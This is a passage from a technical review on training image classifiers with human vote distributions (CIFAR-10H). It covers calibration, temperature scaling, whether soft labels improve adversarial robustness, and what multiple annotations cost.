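| New majority labels | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 0.67 | 0.48 |

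On MNIST, relabelling did not improve LeNet's accuracy but gave more than a third of the improvement in KL divergence, probably because KL divergence heavily penalizes a confident prediction of the writer's digit when everyone reads the picture as something else. On the artificial digits, relabelling gave about 62% of the improvement for all three networks.

The artificial digits also give the clearest evidence that not just any soft label will do. Their machine-made labels were already soft, but they reflected another network's uncertainty, which differed from people's. Networks trained on them matched people worse than networks trained on *hard* labels from people. On the disputed pictures, LeNet trained on the machine-made labels was about 88% accurate when scored against those labels, but about 56% accurate when scored against the human majority. LeNet trained on human soft labels was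 65% accurate against the human majority.

Pavlovic and colleagues checked this by correlating each network's confidence in a picture with the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once. For the network with two hidden layers on artificial digits, the correlation was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with machine-made labels. A strong negative correlation means the network was less confident where people were unsure. The correlations appear to come from pictures the networks trained on, so a network could get a strong correlation by memorizing which targets were soft. The KL divergences are better evidence because they come from separate test pictures.

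On disputed pictures, confidence also varied less between networks with different random starting weights when they were trained on soft labels rather than majority labels.

### From digits to photographs

Pavlovic and colleagues warn against treating their results on digits as evidence about more complex natural images. They chose digits to exclude complications found in such images. A digit is a single shape on a plain background, with nothing hiding part of it and no second object competing for the label, and almost every annotator knows all ten classes equally well. They also kept the networks small and trained them on about 2,000 pictures per dataset, partly to limit memorisation. A large network that can memorise its labels may respond differently to soft labels. Their machine-made labels came from only one method, so a better classifier might produce probabilities closer to people's.

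They repeated one part of the study on photographs, using CIFAR-10S, the probability labels that Collins and colleagues collected for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With four networks, including a small vision transformer, training on soft labels again made confidence vary less between seeds than training on majority labels. They did not work out how much of the accuracy gains on these photographs came from relabelling and how much from softness.

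The method carries over to photographs better than the percentages do, because the contribution of relabelling depends on how often the original label and the crowd's choice differ. They rarely differ in CIFAR-10H, so comparing votes with original labels there mostly measures the effects of softness and human judgment. In a dataset like the artificial digits, the same comparison would have shown a gain of 16 to 20 points on unanimous pictures, with more than half of it coming from relabelling.

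## Calibration and uncertainty that follows human disagreement

Training on human votes makes a network less confident, which can improve its probabilities in two ways. They may better match how often the network is right, a property called *calibration*. If a well-calibrated network labels a thousand pictures with 80% confidence, about 800 of those labels should be correct. The probabilities may also better match how people would split over a particular picture. A network can be well calibrated without matching human disagreement, though papers on soft labels often treat the two as one goal.

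A network that gives every CIFAR-10H picture its majority label with 95% confidence is calibrated as a predictor of one person's answer, because a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority about 95% of the time. But its confidence is the same for an obvious frog as for the deer picture.

### Three measures

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence (the probability of the top class), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

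$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a network's average confidence on the pictures in a bin is 90% and it classifies 80% of them correctly, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that bin is 0.10. The measure uses only the top class's probability, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

The *Brier score* compares the whole prediction $q$ with the votes $p$, picture by picture:

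$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}(q_{ic} - p_{ic})^2$$

For the deer picture, the overconfident prediction (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) has a Brier score of 0.159, and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has a score of 0.006. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is lowest when the prediction equals the votes, but it penalizes near-certainty far less. Suppose 95% of people choose cat and 5% choose dog, and a network gives cat 99.9%. Its Brier score is 0.005 out of a maximum of 2, while its cross-entropy is 0.35, well above the minimum of 0.20 for these votes.

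*Entropy correlation* is the Pearson correlation, across pictures, between the entropy of the human votes and the entropy of the network's prediction. It is high when the network is less certain about the pictures that divide people more. Doubling all the network's entropies would leave it unchanged, so it measures how uncertainty varies between pictures, not its overall level. It also ignores which classes the votes and predictions are split between. A network's entropy combines ambiguity in the picture with gaps in what the network has learned, and *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) notes that the entropy of human labels likewise mixes ambiguity with lack of knowledge.

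### The penalty for an honest 60%

If 60% of people choose dog and 40% choose cat for each of 100 pictures, the majority label is dog for all of them. Measured against the majority labels, a network that always gives dog a probability of 60% is 100% accurate but 60% confident, so its calibration error is 0.40. A network that always gives dog a probability of 100% has a calibration error of zero, although its probabilities don't match people's choices on any of the pictures.

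Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* and tested it on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each on whether one sentence follows from the other. An oracle that reproduces the votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on single labels, had a lower error of 0.14, even though it misclassified about a quarter of the pairs.

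The penalty is smaller on CIFAR-10H, but it can still reverse a ranking. About 5% of votes go against the top class, so a model that reproduced the votes perfectly would have a calibration error of about 0.05 against the majority labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports a lower error, 0.036, for an ordinary ResNet-50 that misclassified 11% of the images.

Measuring against the original labels doesn't solve the problem on CIFAR-10H, because the votes don't match the true odds. The majority label agrees with the original label for 99.2% of pictures but gets only about 95% of the votes, so a network that copied the votes would be underconfident by about four percentage points. If the votes did match the true odds, 60 of the 100 pictures in the example would be dogs, and measuring against the original labels would work.

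Calibration and matching the human votes therefore conflict for a network as accurate as the crowd. This conflict rarely arises for weaker networks, because training on hard labels makes them so overconfident that lowering their confidence improves both. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, for example, soft labels improved both calibration and the match to the votes.

### Confidence after training on votes

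Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on soft labels were, on average, far less confident than those trained on hard labels when they misclassified held-out pictures, but only slightly less confident when they classified them correctly.

Shrinking all of a network's logits by the same factor can look much like the network learning which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Suppose only two classes are plausible, and their logits differ by 8 for one picture and by 2 for another. The network's confidence is 99.97% on the first and 88% on the second. Halving all the logits lowers these to 98.2% and 73%, a drop of less than two points on the first picture and 15 on the second. Networks tend to have smaller gaps between logits when they are wrong, so halving the logits would mostly reduce confidence in errors.

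Singh and colleagues tested more directly whether a network's uncertainty matches people's. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images into ten bands by entropy and took up to 200 from each. The resulting 1,103 images had about three times the usual disagreement. They trained their DINOv2 classifiers on these images, with ten seeds for each kind of label.

| Training target | KL divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
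|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.596 | 0.353 |
| Human label distribution | 0.406 | 0.493 |

Accuracy did not change significantly, so the improvement is in the probabilities. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear fit to the network's entropy explains 24% of the variation in human entropy, up from 12%.

Some of the fall in KL divergence could come from lower overall confidence, since Singh and colleagues did not test a smoothed or rescaled hard-label network. Lower confidence is a weaker explanation for the rise in entropy correlation. Their selection of pictures probably raised both correlations, because a wide range of disagreement is easier to track. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found a rise of about 0.1 on an ordinary sample, from a lower starting point.

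Pavlovic and colleagues found a similar pattern on the CIFAR-10S photographs, where networks trained on soft labels had consistently low confidence in pictures people disagreed about. The pattern was less clear in networks trained on majority labels. However, they tracked confidence during training, so the soft-label networks were being trained on people's disagreement about these same pictures.

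### Whether one temperature would do

Temperature scaling can lower a network's confidence without retraining it. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, and a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Wright and Augenstein applied this correction before comparing losses. With the invented logits for the deer picture (1 for dog, 2.5 for deer and 0 for horse), $T = 2$ changes the prediction from (0.17, 0.77, 0.06) to (0.27, 0.57, 0.16). Researchers usually choose $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on held-out pictures with hard labels.

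Dogah tested two ways of choosing the temperature for ResNets of three sizes, all trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 hard labels. Dogah chose one temperature with hard labels and another with the human votes on half of CIFAR-10H, then compared them on the other half. The temperature chosen with votes was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high, but using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For the ResNet-50, the score fell from 0.139 to 0.136.

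Even that may overstate the benefit, because Dogah chose the first temperature to minimise cross-entropy and the second to minimise the Brier score itself. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to each class's probabilities, gave gaps of the same size. The paper's title fits its language results better, since choosing the temperature with hard labels worsened the score by 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI.

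The small gap on CIFAR-10H shows only how much choosing the wrong temperature worsens the score, because both options are single temperatures. It doesn't show that temperature scaling brings a network close to the votes. No temperature can remove the remaining 0.136. Much of it must come from the pictures that the ResNet-50 misclassified, since a confident error adds almost 2 to a picture's score.

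In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from fitting the temperature to votes, mainly because they used different measures. They drew one vote at random for each picture, computed the calibration error against these votes, and averaged it over 100 draws. This measure does not penalize a network for reporting 60% confidence on pictures where annotators split 60/40. Their ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, was 97.3% accurate. They fitted each correction on 5,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on the other 5,000.

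| Correction | Fitted to | Calibration error | Brier score | Cross-entropy to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.97% | 0.120 | 0.692 |
| One temperature | Majority labels | 4.29% | 0.112 | 0.363 |
| A temperature for each picture | Majority labels | 4.40% | 0.113 | 0.350 |
| One temperature | Smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 0.109 | 0.293 |
| One temperature | One vote per picture | 1.45% | 0.111 | 0.296 |
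| One temperature | All votes | 1.51% | 0.110 | 0.293 |
| Step function of confidence | All votes | 0.72% | 0.115 | 0.340 |
| Matrix applied to the logits | All votes | 1.25% | 0.109 | 0.271 |

Fitting the temperature to majority labels makes it too low, because those labels reward near-certainty even about a picture on which annotators split 60/40. The best temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to all the votes.

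Changing from one to the other hardly affects the Brier score, which agrees with Dogah's result, but lowers the cross-entropy by about a fifth. The difference comes from pictures with a few dissenting votes, where cross-entropy penalizes near-certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Setting the temperature takes few human votes. One vote per picture works as well as about 50, because 5,000 votes are plenty for fitting a single number. The smoothed labels need no extra votes. Tao and colleagues make them by taking the average probability that the network assigns to classes other than the majority label and spreading it over the ten classes. This works only where the network's average uncertainty roughly matches how much people disagree. It evidently does on CIFAR-10H, so most of the gain in calibration there comes from setting the overall level of confidence.

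In practice, too, the method with the best calibration is not always the one that best matches human votes. The step function has the lowest calibration error in the table, but it matches the votes less well than a single temperature fitted to them, and its Brier score is worse than that of a temperature fitted to majority labels.

#### What a temperature leaves undone

Scaling a network's logits by a single temperature cannot help it distinguish pictures people agree on from pictures they disagree on. Suppose the top two logits differ by 6 for each of two pictures, and no other class is plausible. People label the first picture unanimously but split 60/40 on the second. The network is 99.8% confident about both. A temperature of 3 lowers both to 88%, which is too low for the first picture and too high for the second. Any other temperature would also give the two pictures the same confidence.

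Choosing a different temperature for each image doesn't help if the labels contain no disagreement. When Tao and colleagues fitted such a method to majority labels, its calibration error was slightly higher than that of ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all images. They also found that, after ordinary temperature scaling, the gap between the network's confidence and the share of people who chose its top class grew steadily with the entropy of the votes.

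Baan and colleagues found the same limit with text data. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between prediction and votes (half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer bad mismatches, but also fewer near-perfect matches.

It is less clear whether this limit matters much for CIFAR-10H. Wright and Augenstein's networks kept part of the benefit of training on votes after temperature scaling. But the ResNet-50 in the table reached a cross-entropy of 0.293 with one temperature fitted to votes, while the eight networks that Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned on votes scored between 0.26 and 0.35. A strong pretrained network with one fitted temperature seems to match the votes about as well as the 2019 networks trained on them. A fair test would be to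 fine-tune the same ResNet-50 on the same 5,000 sets of votes, but Tao and colleagues compared only corrections made after training.

The best temperature also depends on how people will use the predictions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that combined a ResNet's probabilities with one human label per CIFAR-10H image. Each label was drawn from the image's vote distribution, flattened to imitate less reliable people. The temperature that best calibrated the network on its own did not necessarily give the best combined prediction.

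### Whether hard labels damage the features

Temperature scaling changes only the logits, and no adjustment to them can restore signs of ambiguity that earlier layers have discarded. Training on majority labels does little to preserve those signs, because a barely recognisable dog and an obvious one have the same target.

Sevetlidis derives the cost of such a loss. Let $h(X)$ be the features that a network computes from a picture $X$, and $Y$ the answer of one person. The lowest cross-entropy achievable from the features exceeds the lowest achievable from the picture by

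$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(Y\,|\,X)\,\|\,P(Y\,|\,h(X))\bigr)\bigr]$$

This is zero only if the features preserve everything in the picture that affects the answer probabilities. Sevetlidis illustrates this with artificial data in which one variable decides which of two classes is likelier and another sets the probability of that class, from 0.55 to 0.95. A predictor that uses only the first variable is 75% accurate, the same as one that uses both, but its cross-entropy is 0.562 instead of 0.504. This difference is almost exactly what the formula gives.

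The test on CIFAR-10H used small networks with three seeds. Sevetlidis trained a network on majority labels, froze its *encoder* (the layers that compute the features), and trained a new output stage, or *head*, on the votes. The table compares this method with alternatives. The ± values are 95% intervals.

| Encoder trained on | Next step | Accuracy | KL divergence from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
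| Majority labels | Temperature scaling | 67.4% | 0.847 ± 0.150 |
| Majority labels | New head trained on votes | 70.1% | 0.789 ± 0.097 |
| Majority labels | Whole network fine-tuned on votes | 75.3% | 0.722 ± 0.057 |
| Votes | New head trained on votes | 76.5% | 0.622 ± 0.052 |

Replacing the head closes about a quarter of the gap between the first and last rows, and fine-tuning the whole network closes a little over half. With the encoder frozen, features learned from votes predict votes clearly better than features learned from majority labels.

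It is less clear that the hard-label features do worse because they lack information about ambiguity. The theory predicts equal accuracy and worse probabilities, but the frozen hard-label features also gave accuracy about six points lower, and worse object recognition raises the KL divergence by itself. All four networks are also weak. Sevetlidis's ideal predictor, which knows only the majority label, scores 0.095 overall and 0.497 on the most contested tenth of the pictures, so individual votes matter most there. The encoder trained on votes also kept its lead on those pictures.

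Stronger networks seem to lose less information about human disagreement when trained on hard labels. Battleday and colleagues reweighted the features of classifiers trained this way and predicted human votes well from them. Tao and colleagues reached a cross-entropy of 0.271 just by applying a matrix to the logits of a hard-label network. Sevetlidis likewise cautions that features learned for one loss can still serve another. Sevetlidis designed the experiments to isolate the mechanism, not to estimate how common it is.

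### Networks that never see the votes

When Peterson and colleagues trained eight networks only on CIFAR-10's original labels, the networks' cross-entropy with the human votes ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. More accurate networks did not reliably match the votes better. Shake-Shake was the state of the art among the eight, but its cross-entropy of 0.60 was not among the three lowest.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) changed what the network learns instead of its design. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, they trained networks both to classify pictures and to model which pictures are likely to occur. One network can do both because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The overall size of the logits is therefore free to represent how typical a picture is:

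$$p(x) \propto \sum_k \exp(o_k)$$

A setting $\alpha$ divides training between classifying pictures and modeling them. At 0 the network only classifies, and at 1 it only models the pictures, without labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on ordinary CIFAR-10 data at eleven values of $\alpha$, with three seeds each. The networks trained at 0.8 matched the CIFAR-10H votes best. They suggest that people disagree about pictures that look unusual, and that a network can learn which pictures are unusual without any votes. They describe this as an interpretation made after seeing the results.

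They also give 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between independent groups of people, as the best a model could be expected to reach. That can't be a real limit, because all eight networks fine-tuned on votes in 2019 scored lower, and so did the ResNet-50 with a single fitted temperature. Cross-entropy between groups is infinite whenever one group gives no votes to a class that the other group chose, so the result depends heavily on how one handles the zeros.

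The ordinary classifiers in the comparison used neither label smoothing nor training on the votes. A network trained mostly to model pictures may just be less confident, which would improve its cross-entropy even if its uncertainty were unrelated to which pictures people disagree about. Applying temperature scaling to the networks at every value of $\alpha$ would show how much of the advantage at $\alpha = 0.8$ remains.

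## Resistance to adversarial attack

Confidence also affects how a network scores under *adversarial attack*, a small change to an image computed to make the network fail. Peterson and colleagues found that training on human votes halved the loss on attacked images, and concluded mainly from this that such training makes networks resistant to attack. But a stronger attack in the same study still fooled the networks on 99% of images.

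### Attacking with the gradient

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights. An attacker can instead calculate the gradient for the pixels and change them to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack called the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

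The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack uses only the signs of these entries, changing each number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. With a bound of $\epsilon = 4$ on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a red value of 120 becomes 116 or 124, which people would hardly notice.

Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose changing any one of an image's 3,072 numbers by one unit shifts a logit by 0.001. Changing a single number by 4 then shifts the logit by only 0.004, but changing all of them by 4, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by about 12. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by about 0.2.

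FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. If the loss surface curves, one long step can miss an error that lies close by. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x^t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any number past the bound back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. For any one picture, the runs ended at very similar losses. The researchers conjecture from this that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better than PGD.

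### The attacks on eight networks

Peterson and colleagues had two reasons to expect human labels to improve robustness. The votes show which classes look alike, and similar classes make good targets for an attack, so a network that has learned where people see the boundary between cats and dogs might be harder to trick into confusing them. They also cited work in which distillation had seemed to protect against attacks. If people judge similarity better than networks do, human labels should protect at least as well as distillation.

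They attacked their eight pretrained networks after fine-tuning each on either the original labels or human votes. They tried bounds on the perturbation from 4 to 8, found no significant differences between them, and reported the results for 4. The table gives accuracy and cross-entropy after FGSM, both measured against the original labels. Rows are sorted by gain in accuracy, largest first.

| Network | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, human votes | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, human votes |
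|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, reordered operations | 17% | 29% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 20.8% | 24.5% | 5.65 | 2.83 |

Cross-entropy fell in every network, by 36% to 59%, but accuracy rose in five networks, fell in two and stayed the same in one. ResNet, Wide ResNet and the ResNet variant gained 31 points of accuracy between them, while the other five networks lost one point in total.

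It is unclear whether the networks were attacked on pictures they had already trained on. The results are averages over all 10,000 test pictures, and each network had fine-tuned on 9,000 of those. Peterson and colleagues may have attacked each network only on the 1,000 pictures held out from it, in which case the ten training runs together would cover the whole set without overlap. Or they may have attacked each network on all 10,000, including the 9,000 it had trained on. The comparison between labels is fair either way, because both versions of a network trained on the same pictures, but in the second case the size of the benefit might not carry over to new ones.

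Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0% for networks fine-tuned on original labels and to 1% for those fine-tuned on votes. So for about 99% of pictures, some change within the bound fools a network trained on votes. The accuracy gains under FGSM therefore arose mostly because its single step missed these changes.

The gap between accuracy under FGSM and under PGD is normal for networks without special defences. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 18.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

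Peterson and colleagues also report that PGD raised the loss more slowly in the networks trained on human label distributions, and they conclude that these networks take much more effort to attack. But an attack succeeds as soon as a wrong class gets the highest probability, and the loss can keep rising long after that. A better measure of effort would be the number of steps, or the size of the change to the image, needed to produce the first wrong answer.

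### A lower loss with the same boundary

Lower confidence alone could halve the loss after an attack. If an attack on a two-class network puts the wrong class's logit 8 above the right one's, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{8})$, or about 8.0. Halving all the logits reduces the gap to 4 and the loss to about 4.0, but the answer is still wrong because the *decision boundary*, where the two logits are equal, hasn't moved.

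In the two-class case, halving the logits also leaves the attack unchanged, because it shrinks the gradient without changing the sign of any entry. FGSM therefore produces the same attacked picture, and PGD follows the same path. Once the network is badly wrong, halving the logits roughly halves its loss at every step, which would look like slower growth on a graph. This doesn't explain why the loss also levelled off early in the networks trained on votes. With ten classes, the attacks match only approximately, because rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient.

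A network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every picture is useless as a classifier, but its loss is 2.30 and no attack can raise it. Six of the eight networks trained on votes had a higher loss than that after FGSM.

As Mądry and colleagues explain, a small loss under the worst allowed change would guarantee that the network classifies the picture correctly. If no change within the bound can raise the loss to log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class always keeps more than half the probability. The networks trained on votes had average losses between 2.1 and 4.1 under the weaker attack, so they are far from meeting this condition.

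Collins and colleagues also measured loss after FGSM with a bound of 4, in their experiment that changed the labels of 900 training pictures.

| Labels on the 900 pictures | Loss after FGSM |
|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random labels | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform labels | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H votes | 8.8 ± 1.8 |

Training on human votes gave the lowest loss of the four, but uniform labels gave 78% as much improvement. The 95% interval for hard labels, about 8 to 23, overlaps all the others. The probability labels that Collins and colleagues collected gave a loss of 8.9, practically the same as the votes. They also tried PGD but left out the results because the measure was unstable. The main results don't include accuracy after the attack, so we can't tell from them whether any of the labels made the networks harder to fool.

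Both studies support the narrower claim that networks trained on votes make less confident errors under attack. If the correctly classified pictures in the experiment by Peterson and colleagues added nothing to the loss, the average loss on the misclassified ones corresponds to a probability for the right class of about 0.08% after training on the original labels and 2.4% after training on votes. Less confident errors could help a system that combines the network's probabilities with other evidence, because they would outweigh that evidence less often. They would help less in a system that rejects the least confident predictions, because lowering the confidence of every prediction hardly changes which ones are least confident. Temperature scaling a network trained on hard labels might give much of the same benefit, but neither study tested this.

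### The precedent of defensive distillation

The distillation work that Peterson and colleagues cited is a warning about how to test claims of resistance to adversarial attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which also trains a network on soft labels. It first trains a network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, then uses that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. After training, the second network is used with $T = 1$.

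In early tests, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also did well in a test against FGSM, the attack that the case for human votes mostly relies on. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that FGSM's success rate on the digits dropped from 88% to under 1.5%.

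In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the attacks were failing. Dividing the logits by 100 during training makes the network learn logits about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once $T$ returns to 1, the softmax outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly disappears. If the right class leads by 5, the gradient on its logit is about 0.007, but if it leads by 500, the gradient is around $10^{-217}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, even though images that would fool the network are still close by.

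Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before calculating the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of the digits against the defended network, compared with 86% against an ordinary one. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time on both kinds of network. Peterson and colleagues cited the original defence three years later.

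Training on human votes doesn't hide gradients in the same way. It makes the logits smaller, so if vanishing gradients distorted the 2019 comparison at all, they more likely protected the networks trained on original labels. The lesson about testing still applies, because a defence can withstand FGSM and fail completely against a better attack. PGD has already shown most of that failure in networks trained on human votes.

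### Adversarial training and current tests

The main defence that has held up is *adversarial training*, which attacks the training pictures and trains the network on the results. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

The inner part looks for the most harmful change $\delta$ within the bound, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. This trains the network on the worst case directly, whereas a human label distribution only changes the target for the original picture. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst case kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a bound of 8, twice the bound Peterson and colleagues reported.

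*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers now usually use to test defences. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. An image counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

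RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published defences. These were some of its CIFAR-10 results at a bound of 8 in April 2026.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Highest-ranked defence | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The highest-ranked network used 300 million synthetic pictures in training. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that the 98 defended networks on this leaderboard average 53.4% accuracy under attack. Without an attack, they are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

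AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence's robustness, so careful evaluators add *adaptive* attacks designed for the particular defence. RobustBench lowered one entry's accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 73.1% after an attack that calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of one step in the network. Another entry fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators tried images made to fool the network that the defence was based on.

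Even a perfect defence might not reach 100% accuracy, because attacks at this bound also affect people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which describes the highest-ranked network, asked people to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that this network got wrong. They did about 25% worse on these than on the unaltered versions. If they had got all the other pictures right, their average accuracy would be about 90%. Some attacks therefore change what people see, and votes on the original picture may be the wrong target for the attacked one.

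A limited search found no study that tests training on human votes with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, or that combines human votes with adversarial training. Machine-made soft labels have been tested more. *Soften to Defend* (2024), for example, refines labels using the network's own predictions and tests the result with PGD and AutoAttack. A similar test of human votes would need a control network trained on hard labels and rescaled to the same average confidence. It should also include perturbation bounds of 1 or 2, because PGD leaves almost no accuracy to compare at a bound of 4.

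## How many labels are needed and what they cost

CIFAR-10H cost about $3,900 in wages. Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 workers $1.50 each and kept 511,400 judgments, or 0.75 cents per judgment and 39 cents per image. Collecting as many judgments per image for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cost about $19,000, before any marketplace fee. It would cost twice as much at the $12 an hour that Sucholutsky and colleagues later paid on the same marketplace.

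These prices depend on having only ten classes. A worker can take in ten names around a picture at a glance and click one in about two seconds. A thousand names would not fit on the screen, and few people know them all. Asking a yes-or-no question about each class would take 1,000 answers per person for each picture. At CIFAR-10H's price per click, that is $7.50 per person and about $385 per picture for 51 people. In *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues assembled ten image datasets with several votes per picture, but considered hundreds of classes infeasible because annotation costs grow with the number of classes. A cheaper method has to shortlist the classes first, and the votes then can't record confusion with classes left off the list.

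### What a few votes can show

If a share $p$ of all possible annotators would choose a class, the share among $n$ of them typically misses $p$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the deer picture, treating its 50 votes as the true shares, and to a picture on which 95% of people agree. The last column gives the chance that no annotator chooses horse for the deer picture, even though 8% of people would.

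| Votes | Typical error, 66% share | Typical error, 95% share | Chance of no votes for horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 points | 10 points | 66% |
| 10 | 15 points | 7 points | 43% |
| 50 | 7 points | 3 points | 2% |

Five votes therefore give little information about any one picture. A network can still learn from them, because the errors differ in direction from picture to picture and partly cancel over thousands of pictures.

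In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) reports that the number of votes needed depends on what the network is for. Kohli fine-tuned a language model, not an image classifier, on ChaosNLI, using random subsets of the 100 votes for each sentence pair. Training on all 100 votes gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

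| Votes per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes per item give most of the improvement in matching the distribution, but ranking items by how much they divide people takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular class, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy, which is used for the ranking, also depends on the smaller shares. Entropies calculated from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with those from all 100 votes, while entropies from 20 votes correlated at 0.85. In a smaller experiment on the safety of chatbot conversations, three votes similarly gave 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution but 62% of the improvement in ranking.

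Smoothing the vote counts also helps. With ten votes per item, adding a third of a vote to each of the three classes before converting the counts to proportions achieved 99% of the improvement in KL divergence.

The thresholds may be too low for CIFAR-10H. Kohli used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide when to stop training, which a project with a small budget could not do. ChaosNLI also has much more disagreement than CIFAR-10H. If 5% of people dissent on a photograph, ten votes will be unanimous 60% of the time, and the photograph will look as clear as one on which everyone agrees. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared 5 to 50 votes on CIFAR-10H, but their results are too erratic to show where the benefit levels off.

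### Keeping votes separate or combining them

Extra votes help less if a majority vote reduces them to one label. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the estimate's variance falls like $1/m$ with $m$ separate votes but typically only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority labels, because a majority label is informative only when it could have gone either way. With 50 annotators, the majority is nearly certain unless the chance of a "yes" is within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of one half, so only about that fraction of the items helps locate the boundary.

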